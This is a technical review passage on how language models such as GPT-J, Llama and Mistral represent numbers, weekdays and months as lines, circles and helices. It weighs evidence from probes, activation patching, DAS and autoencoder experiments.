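The helices for $a$ and $b$ start at different token positions. In GPT-J, a few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy them to the last token. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 then produce a helix for $a+b$, and later MLPs turn it into scores for the possible answers. At some layers, nine functions of $a+b$ reproduced the effect of the last token's activation better than 27 principal components did.

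Kantamneni and Tegmark call this the Clock algorithm, but they could not find the step that combines the two helices. They suspect the MLPs use the angle-sum formulas. The work on small networks shows that a circle for $a+b$ can also arise from neurons that take the sum of the two points as input, so finding the circle does not show how the model computed it. In Llama, the helix for $a+b$ explained less of the last token's effect than in the other two models. Kantamneni and Tegmark think Llama may also use other methods, perhaps because its MLPs have a more complex design.

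GPT-J's mistakes provide some independent evidence for a helix. When it gave a wrong number, the answer was 10 too low in 46% of cases and 10 too high in 28%. A helix makes this kind of mistake likely. Adding or subtracting 10 leaves a number in the same position on the circles with periods 2, 5 and 10, and turns it by only 36° on the circle with period 100. Adding or subtracting 1 changes its position on every circle, and would move it nearly four times as far if the circles were all the same size. On a line, the nearest wrong answers are one too high and one too low.

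Failing to carry could also make an answer ten too low. But Kantamneni and Tegmark found that such errors were not significantly more common when the last digits added up to more than ten. Models may get longer sums wrong for different reasons. *Close enough?* (2026) describes an account of ten-digit addition in which noise pushes a carry signal over a digit boundary, so the answer is off by one.

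### How noise rules out the line

Ordinary addition needs only one dimension if the representation is perfect. If every number $a$ sits exactly at position $a$ on a line, adding the positions of $a$ and $b$ gives the position of $a+b$. The geometric argument against a line applies only to sums that wrap around. In a language model, the case against a line also depends on noise.

Kantamneni and Tegmark tested this in an appendix. They took the activations for the numbers 0 to 99 after GPT-J's first layer, reduced them to 50 principal components, and fitted one direction to read the number from them. Its R-squared was 0.997, which most researchers would consider excellent. They then added the readings for two numbers and counted the sum as correct if the total was closer to the reading for the right answer than to any other. For sums below 100, this method was right less than 20% of the time,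 while GPT-J itself was right more than 80% of the time.

Small errors in reading each number can explain the size of the gap. The numbers from 0 to 99 have a variance of 833, so an R-squared of 0.997 leaves an error variance of 2.5, or a typical error of 1.6. Adding two readings raises the typical error to 2.2. If the errors are independent and follow a normal distribution, rounding the total gives the right answer only 18% of the time. Getting 80% of sums right would require an R-squared of about 0.9999.

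Errors matter much less on a circle. Suppose a probe for each coordinate of the circle with period 10 also had an R-squared of 0.997. The angle of each number would then typically be off by about 2.2°, and the sum of two angles by about 3.1°. Neighbouring digits are 36° apart, so the sum would have to be off by more than 18°, almost six times the typical error, to change the last digit. Even if the errors were three times as large, the last digit would be right 94% of the time.

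The line is still useful in combination with the circle. Once the circle has fixed the last digit, the line only needs to distinguish between totals that are ten apart. With a typical error of 2.2, it gives the correct total 97% of the time. Together, the two imprecise components can identify a total that neither could identify alone, just as a clock's minute hand gives the precise minute and its hour hand shows the hour.

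Researchers had already found a similar split in a GPT-2 model fine-tuned on addition. According to *Close enough?*, its MLP layers mainly used slow waves to approximate the size of the answer, and its attention layers used fast waves to compute the exact remainder.

The appendix is only a preliminary test, as its authors acknowledge. It does not test addition on GPT-J's actual circles, which are smaller for shorter periods and so may be less precise than the calculation above assumes. The R-squared of 0.997 is probably too high, because with 50 components and only 100 numbers, even random labels would give about 0.5 on the data used for fitting. Errors on held-out numbers would be larger, which would make the line even less suitable for exact addition.

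In this test, "noise" means any difference between a number's position on the line and its ideal position. The readings use one fixed activation per number, so each number's error is always the same, and a later layer could in principle learn to correct it. But that would take more than adding positions along a line.

### Size on a line

Other researchers have described the same models' numbers quite differently. The descriptions are easiest to compare for a single number:

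| Description | Where 57 lies |
|---|---|
| Size on a line | At 57, or at 5.83 on a logarithmic scale with base 2 |
| One circle per digit | 5 at 180° on the tens circle and 7 at 252° on the units circle |
| Helix | At 57 on an axis, and at 205°, 252°, 144° and 180° on the circles with periods 100, 10, 5 and 2 |

In *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024) argue that models encode a number's value along a single direction. They asked Llama 2 and Mistral 7B to add numbers with 2 to 10 digits, and trained single-direction probes to predict each number's logarithm. The probes' R-squared was very high at every layer, and a small neural network did no better.

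A high R-squared is easy to achieve on these numbers because they range from tens to billions. If the numbers of each length are evenly spread, a probe that has learned only how many digits a number has would reach 0.99. Zhu and colleagues noticed that probes at the earliest layers behaved roughly this way. At every layer, their probes placed fewer than half of the numbers within 1% of the true value. The models represent approximate size along one direction, but these probes do not show that the models represent exact numbers that way.

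A logarithmic line would also be awkward for addition. Adding the logarithms of two numbers gives the logarithm of their product, so a network would have to convert both numbers to another form before adding them.

Zhu and colleagues ran two interventions, which support different conclusions. In one, they pushed Mistral's last token along the probe's direction for the answer, and the model gave a larger number in up to 73% of cases. Approximate size seems to affect the answer, although the test counted any increase as a success.

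In the other intervention, they replaced the activation of one digit with that of a 9 in a different number. In 5678 + 1234, replacing the 7 this way raised the answer from 6912 to 6932, as if the first number had been 5698. A probe had found that the activation at that position also contains the value of the digits read so far, which would be 567 in the original and 999 in the replacement. Later layers evidently used the digit from this position and not that value.

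### Digits on circles

The digit account fits that result well. Levy and Geva's circular probes recovered numbers accurately with one circle per digit, but almost never with a single circle for the whole number. Kantamneni and Tegmark point out that decimal digits are close to a helix with periods 10, 100 and so on.

The two descriptions differ slightly for the tens digit. A circle for the tens digit alone would put 50 and 59 at the same point, whereas a circle with period 100 puts 59 almost next to 60. In GPT-J, 93 lies between 89 and 95, which favours the circle with period 100, at least for numbers below 100.

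In Llama 3 8B, the direction that encodes an answer's tens digit also depends on its hundreds digit. In *Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3*, Yan (2026) edited the last token's activation on three-digit sums after layer 16, when that activation almost completely determines the answer. To change 423 into 453, Yan subtracted a direction for "tens digit 2" and added one for "tens digit 5". This worked if both directions came from answers in the four hundreds, but usually failed if they came from answers with a different hundreds digit. Rotating those directions by a suitable amount largely restored the effect, while random rotations did not.

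No value of the tens digit has a fixed direction over the full range of answers, though each might seem to have one if you looked only at answers in the four hundreds. A circle with period 1,000 would produce some of this rotation, because the step from 423 to 453 would point 36° away from the step from 523 to 553. But the digit directions may also depend on the context in a way that no sum of circles can describe, which would be a nonlinear encoding in the sense used earlier.

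### Neurons and rules of thumb

Nikankin and colleagues' 2024 account seems the hardest to reconcile with the helix. Kantamneni and Tegmark summarise it as the claim that language models do arithmetic with heuristics in particular neurons rather than with one definite algorithm.

Part of the conflict is only a difference in description. McCracken and colleagues give the example of a neuron that reads a circle with period 6 and is active when a number is within 1 of a multiple of 6. We can call this a heuristic, because it narrows down the answer with a simple rule, but it is also a weighted sum of the circle's coordinates followed by a threshold. Many such neurons with different periods and phases can together pick out one answer, which is also how the small networks finish a modular sum.

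The number of neurons involved does not distinguish the accounts either. Sager and colleagues varied the number of neurons used for the same computation with angles from about 154 to 254 of a layer's 256 by changing only how training adjusted each neuron's weights. In GPT-J, about 1% of the neurons were enough to get 80% of the test sums right. When Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced those neurons' inputs with periodic functions of $a$, $b$ and $a+b$, plus a linear term for each, the model kept roughly three quarters of its performance.

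The accounts do conflict over how the neurons' outputs lead to the answer. If the heuristics are independent, each neuron should directly raise the scores of certain answers, and the model needs no shared representation of the sum. If the model uses a helix, some neurons should write the sum into a few common directions and others should read it from there. The patching results for $a+b$ support the helix in GPT-J. The evidence for Llama is less clear, because some of its most important neurons have patterns that Kantamneni and Tegmark did not see in GPT-J.

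*Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) reports evidence for shared directions in Llama too. It identifies 28 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B that write to components with particular periods, as part of a base-ten addition mechanism that the model also uses for calculations with months. This does not rule out additional heuristics, and a model could easily use both them and the shared mechanism.

One model can therefore contain a line for size, circles for digits and neurons that follow simple rules. The evidence counts against the stronger claims that the model gets exact sums by moving along the line and that each digit has one direction that stays the same in every number. Periodic components alone do not prove that a model adds with circles, since Fu and colleagues found them even in an LSTM whose digits no linear probe could read. The main evidence for the helix in GPT-J is the patching results and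 the cases where the model's answer is off by ten.

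## Does the model use the weekday and month circles?

A network can contain a shape that it never uses, so the patching results on GPT-J are stronger evidence of use than a good fit to a helix. If no later layer uses the circle of weekdays, representing weekdays in more than one dimension has no effect on what the model does. GPT-2's activations, for example, contain clear circles of weekdays and months, but the model does no better than guessing at counting forwards through the calendar.

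Engels and colleagues tested this with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is". They paired every starting day with durations of one to seven days, for 49 weekday prompts, and every starting month with durations of one to twelve months, for 144 month prompts.

| Correct answers | Weekdays (of 49) | Months (of 144) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
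| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |

Random guessing would get about 7 of the weekday problems and 12 of the month problems right. Llama and Mistral did very badly on the same kind of problem written as plain modular arithmetic, such as "5 + 3 (mod 7)", so their success with the calendar problems doesn't come from a general ability to compute remainders.

### Putting a different day on the circle

To find out whether Llama and Mistral use their circles, Engels and colleagues changed the day's position on the circle and checked whether the answer changed to match. At each layer, they followed four steps:

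1. Collect the activations at the day's token from all the prompts and reduce them to five principal components.
2. Fit a circular probe, which maps the five components to a plane where the days lie at equal angles on a circle of radius 1.
3. Choose a new day and calculate its ideal point $c$ on that circle.
4. Replace the activation with the average over all prompts, shifted so that the probe reads exactly $c$.

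In symbols, the new activation is

$$x^* = \bar{x} + W^\top P^+\,(c - PW\bar{x}),$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the average activation, $W$ extracts the five components and $P$ is the probe. The pseudoinverse $P^+$ finds the smallest change in the five components that moves the probe's reading to $c$.

Averaging matters because the activation may also contain information about the original day outside the plane, and later layers could use it. After step 4, everything outside the plane is the same for every prompt. If the prompt was "Two days from Monday is" and the new day is Thursday, a model that uses the day encoded in the plane should answer Saturday.

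Engels and colleagues tried every other day or month on every prompt, in 294 weekday and 1,584 month interventions. They measured how much higher the model scored the new answer than the old one. In the early layers, setting the point on the circle had almost the same effect as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about the new day. The effect faded around layers 15 to 17, where the model copies the day to the last token, so changing it at its original position comes too late.

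The plane therefore contains enough information for the rest of the model to identify the day. This result doesn't rule out other sources, because the averaging removed any others. In Llama 3.1 8B, the weekday centroids span six dimensions, and in an ordinary run the model may also use the four outside the plane.

Intervening on the circle also usually worked better than a simpler intervention that copied all five principal components from a prompt about the new day. But the simpler intervention left the rest of the activation unchanged, including any traces of the old day. The circle's advantage may therefore come from averaging the rest of the activation rather than from a better choice of dimensions.

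### Does the answer depend on the angle?

As the table of weekday readings showed, the seven days have different positions even along a single direction, so a model could in principle use only that direction. Placing the days on a circle therefore can't show whether the model uses both coordinates.

Engels and colleagues therefore moved the point to different positions in the plane at layer 5 of Mistral, using 100 angles and 21 radii from 0 to twice the normal radius, and recorded the day the model answered for each position. The answer depended on the angle, which requires both coordinates. If later layers used only one direction, moving the point at right angles to it would never change the answer, and a map of the answers would consist of parallel stripes.

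This is the most direct evidence in the study that the model's representation of the weekday is multidimensional, but it doesn't show how the model counts forwards. The wedge-shaped regions would appear whether the model rotated the point by two steps or first identified the day and then looked up "Monday plus two" in a table. The model would also never produce most of the 2,100 positions by itself, so its reaction to them may differ from its normal behaviour.

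### A plane found without calendar questions

The researchers derived the circular probe from the same prompts they used to test it. To check whether the plane was specific to those prompts, they repeated the intervention in the weekday plane that their sparse autoencoder had found at layer 8 of Mistral. The autoencoder was trained on more than a billion tokens of general text, but the researchers still needed the calendar prompts to find each day's angle within the plane.

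| Average lead of the new answer over the old one | Layer 8 | Layer 6, with the layer 8 probe |
|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on calendar prompts | 2.58 | −0.03 |
| Probe in the autoencoder's plane | 2.01 | 2.32 |

These scores are differences in log-odds, so a lead of 2.58 means the new answer is about 13 times as likely as the old one. At layer 8, the trained probe did slightly better than the autoencoder's plane. But when the researchers used the layer 8 probes two layers earlier, the trained one stopped working, while the autoencoder's plane worked as well as before. Erasing the day would produce a lead near zero, because across all pairs of days neither the old answer nor the new one has an advantage.

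Nearby layers have similar activations, so a real feature found in one should also work in the others. Engels and colleagues suggest that the autoencoder may have found a truer, or at least more robust, version of the feature. The trained probe may have fit details of layer 8 that happened to separate the days in 49 prompts. A probe can therefore control a model well at one layer without having found the plane the model uses more generally.

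### A circle for the answer

All these interventions changed the starting day. At the last token, where the model produces its answer, the leading principal components showed no circle. Engels and colleagues then subtracted everything a linear regression could predict from the starting day alone or the duration alone. At layer 25 of Mistral, the remainder formed a very clear circle of answers.

The subtraction doesn't create or distort this circle. For any fixed starting day or duration, the seven values of the other input lead to each answer exactly once, so the answers' positions on a circle average to the centre. The regression therefore removes the two inputs, which had hidden the circle, and leaves the part that depends on the answer.

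Engels and colleagues took this as a sign that Mistral might add using angles, as in the Clock or Pizza algorithms. But the circle is at layer 25 of 32, and by then the model could have already worked out the answer by another method and be storing it as a circle.

### Adding months in base ten

The experiments in *Arithmetic in the Wild* indicate that Llama 3.1 8B uses another method. For "six months after August", the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, as it would in an ordinary sum, and later layers turn 14 into February.

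The researchers asked the model to add durations of up to two full cycles to months, weekdays and hours of the day, and to add plain numbers up to 100. To find where the model combines the two inputs, they first used distributed alignment search (DAS). DAS learns a subspace of the activations where swapping values between two prompts changes the output in a chosen way. For instance, copying only the duration from "six months after October" into "two months after April" should change the answer from June to October.

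At the last token, just before the MLP in layer 18, DAS could swap the starting month in 93% of test pairs and the duration in 97%. Just after the MLP, swapping the starting month mostly stopped working, but swapping the whole answer worked in 85% of pairs. This MLP therefore seems to do much of the adding. The same change happened at layer 18 for weekdays, hours and plain sums.

If the model rotated August's point by six steps, a circle for the answer should appear at this layer. Circular probes detected the starting month's circle at that month's token throughout the model, but did not reliably detect the answer's circle at the last token until layers 22 to 25.

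The probes used only the five leading principal components, which weakens this evidence. In Mistral, those components did not show a clear circle until Engels and colleagues subtracted the inputs, and the same could be true at layer 18 of Llama.

### Swapping months and sums

The researchers then transferred activations between the two kinds of question, using the subspaces that DAS had learned for each. If the model answers "six months after August" by computing 6 + 8, then copying the answer part of that activation into a plain sum such as "3 + 5 =" should make it output 14. It gave the expected total in more than 60% of cases, counting answers exactly 100 too high, such as 114. The extra 100 may appear because calendar questions never involve sums that large, so the model doesn't have to represent the hundreds digit when answering them.

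The transferred activation also distinguished totals of 3 and 15, although both correspond to March. A circle of twelve months puts 3 and 15 at the same point, so it can't explain the difference. At that stage, the model must have information about the total that the month alone doesn't give.

The model sometimes had the right total even when it gave the wrong month. For example, the total for "twenty months after October" is 30, which corresponds to June. When the researchers transferred activations from month questions the model had answered wrongly, the plain sum still came out correct in 63% of cases. Many of the model's mistakes therefore seem to happen when it converts the total into a month.

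Transfers in the other direction worked too. Activations from "6 + 8 =" made the model answer "February" to an unrelated month question. Across months, weekdays and hours, the best transfers gave the expected answer at least 40% of the time, and for months they were about as accurate as the model normally is.

Weekdays fit less neatly because they have no standard numbering. To predict the results of these transfers, the researchers had to assume that Monday is 5. In another experiment, the results were most consistent if Saturday was 0, which would make Monday 2. The researchers say they don't understand how the model numbers the days. Because they could choose from seven numberings, a good match for weekdays is weaker evidence than the same match for months, where January is naturally 1.

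### Steering months with number probes

The shared representation consists of circles with periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, much like those in the number helix. The researchers trained probes for these circles only on plain sums, then used the probes to change the model's answers to calendar questions.

To steer towards a total $n'$, they set the two readings for each period $T$ to

$$10\,r_T\left(\cos\frac{2\pi n'}{T},\ \sin\frac{2\pi n'}{T}\right),$$

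where $r_T$ is the radius that the probes measured on the original prompt. Setting the total to 6, for instance, should make the model answer "June" whatever the question was. On average, the most likely answer moved to the intended month, day or hour.

The factor of 10 is a serious qualification because it made the radii ten times as large as the model had produced, although the angles were plausible for a normal activation. Even with such large radii, steering worked well on "Seven months after January" but largely failed on "Three months after January". The researchers suggest that these features alone may not fully override what later layers compute. The probes' weights may also point partly away from the directions in which the model stores the features, so a large push along the weights would change the features only a little.

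### The neurons that plain sums and dates share

The neurons in layer 18 provide evidence without such large changes. The researchers chose the 28 neurons that wrote most strongly into the subspace for the answers to plain sums. These included every neuron that met the same threshold for a calendar task, except one for hours. The researchers then set the outputs of the 28 neurons to zero and, in a separate test, kept them and set the other neurons in that layer's MLP to zero.

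| Accuracy (%) | Normal | Without the 28 | Only the 28 | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays, 1 to 7 days later | 92 | 41 | 90 | 14 |
| Months, 1 to 12 months later | 81 | 37 | 78 | 8 |
| Hours, 1 to 24 hours later | 93 | 51 | 81 | 4 |
| Plain sums | 95 | 24 | 86 | 0.5 |

The 28 neurons make up about 0.2% of the layer's MLP but account for most of its contribution to performance on all four tasks. Accuracy is still well above chance without them, so the model must also have other ways to reach some answers.

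Most of these neurons help explain how the model combines two angles. Each neuron in Llama's MLP multiplies two weighted sums of the activation, after passing one of them through a nonlinear function. For questions about hours, 17 of the 28 neurons took one weighted sum mainly from the starting time and the other mainly from the duration. Their product is the kind that appears in the angle-sum formulas. The outputs of neurons with the same period then add up to a vector whose angle represents the total. For "four hours after 18:00", the vectors on the circles with periods 2, 5, 10 and 20 all pointed close to the position of 22.

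The shorter periods help the model separate the right answer from nearby ones, as extra frequencies did in the small networks. When the researchers removed only the two neurons with period 2, the model gave more probability to the months just before and after the right one.

### Do mistakes at the end of the year rule out rotation?

A model that rotates around a circle should answer "four months after November" as accurately as "four months after January". Llama 3.1 8B correctly answered every month question that stayed within the calendar year, but only 55% of those that continued into another year. For weekdays the figures were 95% and 65%, and for hours 100% and 61%.

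However, the size of this gap depends on the model or the prompt. For durations of up to twelve months, Llama 3.1 8B correctly answered about two thirds of the questions that crossed into a new year. Engels and colleagues found that Llama 3 8B, an earlier version, correctly answered 77 of 78 such questions, but they used a different prompt and compared only the scores of the twelve month names. The mistakes at the end of the year are therefore weaker evidence against rotation than the transfers that distinguish 3 from 15.

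Mistral may not use base ten for dates. Of its 19 wrong answers about months, 17 were one month too early. As with GPT-J's sums, noise on circles with periods 2, 5 and 10 would not usually cause this mistake. On a circle of twelve months, neighbouring months are the easiest to confuse. But Mistral could also make this mistake by counting the starting month as the first month, whichever representation it uses.

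### How the two accounts fit together

The two studies examined different stages of the calculation. Engels and colleagues changed the starting day or month at its own token and found that a circle there was enough to determine the answer. The other study examined how the last token combines the inputs and found ordinary addition. In Llama, the likely sequence is:

| Stage | Where | Representation of "six months after August" |
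|---|---|---|
| Starting month | The token "August" | August's point on a circle of twelve months |
| Addition | Last token, layer 18 | 14 on circles with periods 2, 5, 10, 20 and 50 |
| Answer | Last token, layers 22 to 25 | February's point on a circle of twelve months |

The month is therefore still multidimensional under the base-ten account. The circle with period 2 needs one direction and each of the other four needs two, so together they occupy nine dimensions. Probing for a month along one direction would lose information at every stage. A circular probe could also fail if it had the wrong period for its position in the model. At layer 18, a researcher who looked only for a circle of twelve months might conclude that the last token did not yet contain the answer.

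No experiment yet shows how the model gets from August's point on the circle to the number 8, and the researchers did not analyse how it turns 14 into February. The interventions on the starting month come from Llama 3, whereas the base-ten experiments come from Llama 3.1. A direct test would use one model for the whole calculation and move March to August's point in "six months after March". The circles at layer 18 should then represent 14 instead of 9.

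Other calendar questions may need different methods. Neither study included questions such as which month comes four months before July or how many months separate July from September.

### Can patching create the effect it finds?

Most of this evidence relies on changing part of an activation and watching the output. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that such a change can produce the expected output by activating a pathway the model doesn't normally use.

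Their simplest example is a network that outputs its input $x$. It has three hidden units:

$$h = (x,\,0,\,x), \qquad y = 2h_2 + h_3.$$

The third unit passes information from the input to the output. The first varies with the input but doesn't affect the output, and the second would affect the output but is always zero.

Suppose we run the network on 1 and patch in a value from a run on 5. Replacing the third unit changes the output to 5, as it should. Patching along the direction $(1,1,0)/\sqrt{2}$ also gives 5, even though that direction doesn't involve the third unit. The hidden units change from $(1,0,1)$ to $(3,2,1)$, so the output is $2\times2+1=5$. The first unit differs by 4 between the two runs, and the patch adds half of that difference to the second unit, which is normally 0.

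They found a similar effect in GPT-2. The model had to complete a sentence about two people with the right name. If Mary and John go to a shop and John hands over some milk, for example, the model should name Mary as the recipient. They used DAS to find a direction that represented the order of the names, first inside the MLP of layer 8 and then in the residual stream. They measured how much of the model's preference for the right name each patch removed. A result above 100% means that, on average, the model came to prefer the wrong name.

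| What they patched | Inside the MLP | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The direction found by DAS | 47% | 141% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 14% | 128% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 124% |

The disconnected part is the component of the direction that can't affect later computation. For the residual stream, Makelov and colleagues counted only the attention heads that matter most for this task as later computation. Inside the MLP, most of the effect depended on the disconnected part, and patching everything slightly strengthened the right answer. In the residual stream, all three patches had similar effects.

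They argue that patching the residual stream is safer than patching an MLP because everything the model writes at a token position goes through the residual stream. An MLP is only one of several routes, so patching one can make a signal appear to pass through the MLP when it normally bypasses it.

### Is it really an illusion?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed DAS, rejected this interpretation in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They showed that the test of removing the disconnected part also rejects the third unit in the toy network, which everyone agrees carries the signal. Part of that unit's direction cancels out when the network computes $2h_2+h_3$. With that part removed, patching from 5 into 1 gives an output of only 1.8, an 80% smaller effect.

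They also argued that the GPT-2 example was too weak to count as a discovery, because the patch inside the MLP changed which name the model preferred in only 4.2% of cases. Makelov and colleagues had already replied to this kind of objection in the original paper, arguing that several components share the task, so one that shifts the preference by almost half is important even if it rarely changes the answer by itself.

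The reply shows that no single test of this kind can settle whether a direction is genuine. The practical problem remains, because a researcher who sees only the toy network's output can't tell which pathway produced it. The two sides disagree in part about whether to call the second pathway an illusion or a fact about the network.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, found that three common intervention methods, including DAS, moved activations away from those the model normally produces. They consider this harmless if the difference doesn't affect later layers, but misleading if it activates a hidden pathway or changes behaviour that the experiment doesn't measure.

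Patching one coordinate of a circle can easily produce such unnatural activations. Suppose we patch only the horizontal coordinate of the ideal weekday circle from Monday into Wednesday. Monday is at (1, 0) and Wednesday is at (−0.22, 0.97), so the result is (1, 0.97), which is 40% further from the centre than any real day. The nearest day by angle is Tuesday, so a model that reads the angle would probably behave as if the day were Tuesday, although neither prompt mentioned it. A failed patch along one direction may therefore mean that the researcher changed only part of a multidimensional feature.

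### When a part has more effect than the whole

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) report in *Whose Effect Is It?* that patching along directions learned by DAS often changes the output more than replacing the whole activation does. On CausalGym, a benchmark for methods like DAS, the typical DAS score was two to three times the score for replacing the whole activation.

They prove that, for small changes, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole. If replacing the whole activation moves a score by 4 and one direction moves it by 6, the remaining directions must move it by −2. That direction's larger effect doesn't mean it isolates the concept better. DAS usually finds such directions because its training rewards larger effects. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained it to match the effect of the input itself, most of the excess disappeared.

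This check raises few concerns about the interventions on the weekday circle. Engels and colleagues fitted their probes to the names of the days, not to the model's output, so the training never rewarded a larger effect on that output. They intervened in the residual stream, and the effect came close to that of replacing the whole activation but generally didn't exceed it. The main exception is the map of answers by angle and radius, which deliberately used unnatural points.

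The base-ten account is more open to doubt because its DAS subspaces came from training that rewards larger effects. But that training can't easily explain the transfers between tasks. The researchers trained the months subspace to produce month names, and they trained the sums subspace on sums alone. Neither kind of training rewarded the answer "14" after a transfer from "six months after August". Replacing whole activations, which involves no learned subspace, also showed the answer to calendar questions appearing at the last token around layer 18.

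The model probably uses the total it computes for a month question, such as 14. The transfer alone doesn't show this, because it could reveal a total that the model computes but doesn't use. But removing the 28 neurons that add ordinary numbers reduced accuracy on month questions by more than half, and it should have had little effect if the model never used the total.

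## Can a circle appear without a multidimensional feature behind it?

Researchers have tested a few circles by intervention, including the one for weekdays. For most others, the evidence is a plot of principal components, and a ring in such a plot can mislead. It may appear because the model packs many correlated one-dimensional features into too few dimensions, or PCA may have produced an arc from values that are merely ordered. The circle may also be real but represent a different concept.

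### Words that help to reconstruct each other

Overlapping features usually add noise to one another's readings, but they can also help if they tend to occur together. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* demonstrates this with autoencoders trained on bags of words. Each input records which of 10,000 common words appear in a passage of Wikipedia, with a 1 for each word that is present and a 0 for each that is absent. The autoencoder compresses this list into far fewer numbers and then tries to rebuild it. It gives each word $i$ a vector $w_i$, and reconstructs the word's entry $f_i$ as

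$$\hat f_i = \max\Big(0,\ |w_i|^2 f_i + \sum_{j\neq i}(w_i\cdot w_j)\,f_j + b_i\Big).$$

The sum is the interference from the other words. Because "December" and "Christmas" have similar vectors, the presence of "December" raises the reconstruction of "Christmas", which is usually right. The researchers call this constructive interference. In an extreme case, the autoencoder barely reconstructed "Beatles" when it was the only word in the input, but the word's R-squared was above 0.5 in real passages because related words supplied the missing signal.

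Months also have useful correlations, since a passage that mentions January is more likely to mention December or February than August. In an autoencoder with 1,000 dimensions, the vectors for the twelve months formed a circle in their first two principal components, and the raw data also formed a circle before any training.

An idealised example shows how the circle helps the autoencoder reconstruct neighbouring months that occur together. Suppose the twelve months are spaced at equal angles in a plane, with lengths chosen so that the autoencoder keeps exactly what lies in the plane. The overlap between two months is then $\tfrac16\cos(30^\circ\times\text{gap})$. Leaving aside a constant, January's reconstruction is 0.17 when only January is present, 0.46 when December and February are present too, and 0.62 when every month from November to March is present. When all twelve are present,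 the contributions cancel.

The same overlaps also cause false positives. If January is missing from that last group of five, its reconstruction is still 0.46. The autoencoder can reduce such errors by using a negative $b_i$ and replacing negative totals with zero, so it can use helpful interference while filtering out harmful interference.

### Tight spaces and small weights

A tight bottleneck, where the autoencoder has far fewer dimensions than words, encourages this kind of solution. So does weight decay, a common training penalty on the sum of the squared weights. That sum is $d$ if each of $d$ words gets a vector of length 1, but only $m$ if the autoencoder keeps just the $m$ directions in which the data vary most. For 10,000 words in 1,000 dimensions, the second solution has a tenth of the penalty.

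The researchers trained small autoencoders on twelve artificial months and varied the number of dimensions in the bottleneck. With fewer than six dimensions, the months formed a circle. With six to ten, the autoencoders instead stored months in opposite pairs, like the network that stored A minus B in one number. With twelve, each month had its own direction at right angles to the others.

Similarly, with the real text, the vectors for the months became nearly perpendicular to each other as the number of dimensions grew, while the first ten Roman numerals stayed in order. Clusters of words with related meanings also faded in larger autoencoders, but came back when the researchers added weight decay.

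### Presence and value

Compression can't explain every circle. Networks trained on modular addition form circles even though each pair of numbers appears only once in the data, so no two numbers are correlated. The researchers therefore distinguish presence-coding features from value-coding ones. A presence-coding feature indicates whether something is present, such as the word "January", and a linear classifier can detect it. A value-coding feature is a quantity that a weighted sum can recover, such as a city's longitude or the cosine of an angle.

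The researchers trained one network to add modulo 113 and another to give the direction from one American city to another. They kept only the embedding directions that carried the sines and cosines or the map coordinates, and replaced everything else in the embeddings with its average. The networks still answered 94% and 93% of test questions correctly. When the researchers removed those directions instead, accuracy fell to 3% and 22%. These networks need the circle and the map to do their tasks, whereas the bag-of-words autoencoder needs the circle of months only because it has too few dimensions to give each word its own.

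The definitions alone don't separate the two cases. An ideal circle of months satisfies both, since a threshold can detect any one month and a weighted sum can read the cosine. The paper's practical test compares the arrangement with how often the features occur together. If they don't match, presence coding is an unlikely explanation. But a match proves little, since a language model might benefit from both compressing the months and calculating with them.

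### Twelve features or one?

Suppose a model's activations for the twelve months lie on a circle in a plane. The months could be represented by twelve correlated one-dimensional features or by one two-dimensional feature. Both descriptions give exactly the same activation for an input that names a single month, so no probe or plot of such inputs can distinguish them.

Twelve separate month features and a single two-dimensional feature can give different results when an input names several months. Separate features add, so January and March together should give a point at February's angle, 1.73 times as far from the centre as a real February. January and July should cancel and look like no month. A two-dimensional feature has only one value at a time. Given two months, it might take the value of one of them or fall somewhere between them, but there is no reason for it to lie outside the circle.

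This test needs an activation that summarises a whole passage, because a month's own token normally names only one month. Gupta and colleagues' sentences mentioning two possible days come close to meeting this requirement. Adding the features for two neighbouring days at full strength would have put the activation 1.8 radii from the centre. The activation moved inwards, so the model was not adding two full-strength day features, though it could still have been adding two weaker ones.

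Another test is to train a wider network on the same text. The circle should disappear if it exists only because of compression, but remain if the network calculates with the sine and cosine. Nobody seems to have tried this systematically with language models, and wider models usually differ in other ways too.

A circle made by superposition may also occupy more than two dimensions. In the bag-of-words autoencoder, a linear readout recovered which months were present with an R-squared of 0.98. Two dimensions could not hold that much information about twelve words unless the words were almost perfectly correlated, so the months must differ in many other directions that a plot of the two leading components leaves out. For a single-direction probe, those directions matter more than whether we count the months as one feature or twelve, because they may let the probe recover the month's number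 even though the plot shows a ring.

### Circles from word counts

Karkada and colleagues show mathematically why the months form a circle, starting from how often words appear near each other. For words $i$ and $j$, let $P_{ij}$ be the probability of finding them together and $P_i$ and $P_j$ their separate frequencies. Their measure of association is

$$M_{ij} = \frac{P_{ij}-P_iP_j}{\tfrac12\,(P_{ij}+P_iP_j)},$$

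which is zero if the words occur together exactly as often as chance predicts. Earlier work had shown that simple word embeddings such as word2vec approximately learn the leading eigenvectors of this table, each scaled by the square root of its eigenvalue.

Now suppose that the association between two months depends only on the gap between them, so $M_{ij}=C(j-i)$. January and February are then as strongly associated as June and July. To find the eigenvectors, multiply the table by a wave that goes round $m$ times a year:

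$$\sum_j C(j-i)\cos\frac{2\pi mj}{12} = \lambda_m\cos\frac{2\pi mi}{12},\qquad \lambda_m=\sum_{g} C(g)\cos\frac{2\pi mg}{12},$$

where $g$ runs over the twelve possible gaps. This follows from writing $j=i+g$ and expanding the cosine. The sine terms cancel because a gap of three months forwards counts the same as three months backwards. The same calculation works for the sine wave, with the same $\lambda_m$. Each pair of waves therefore places the months around a circle of radius $\sqrt{\lambda_m/6}$. If the association fades smoothly with the gap, the slowest wave has the largest eigenvalue, so the leading two components show the months going round once.

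A plot of the two leading components can show a perfect ring even when the months don't lie in a plane. For example, if the association halves with every extra month between the words, the plot shows a perfect ring, but that main circle contains only 44% of the spread among the months. A second circle contains 22%, and faster waves contain the rest.

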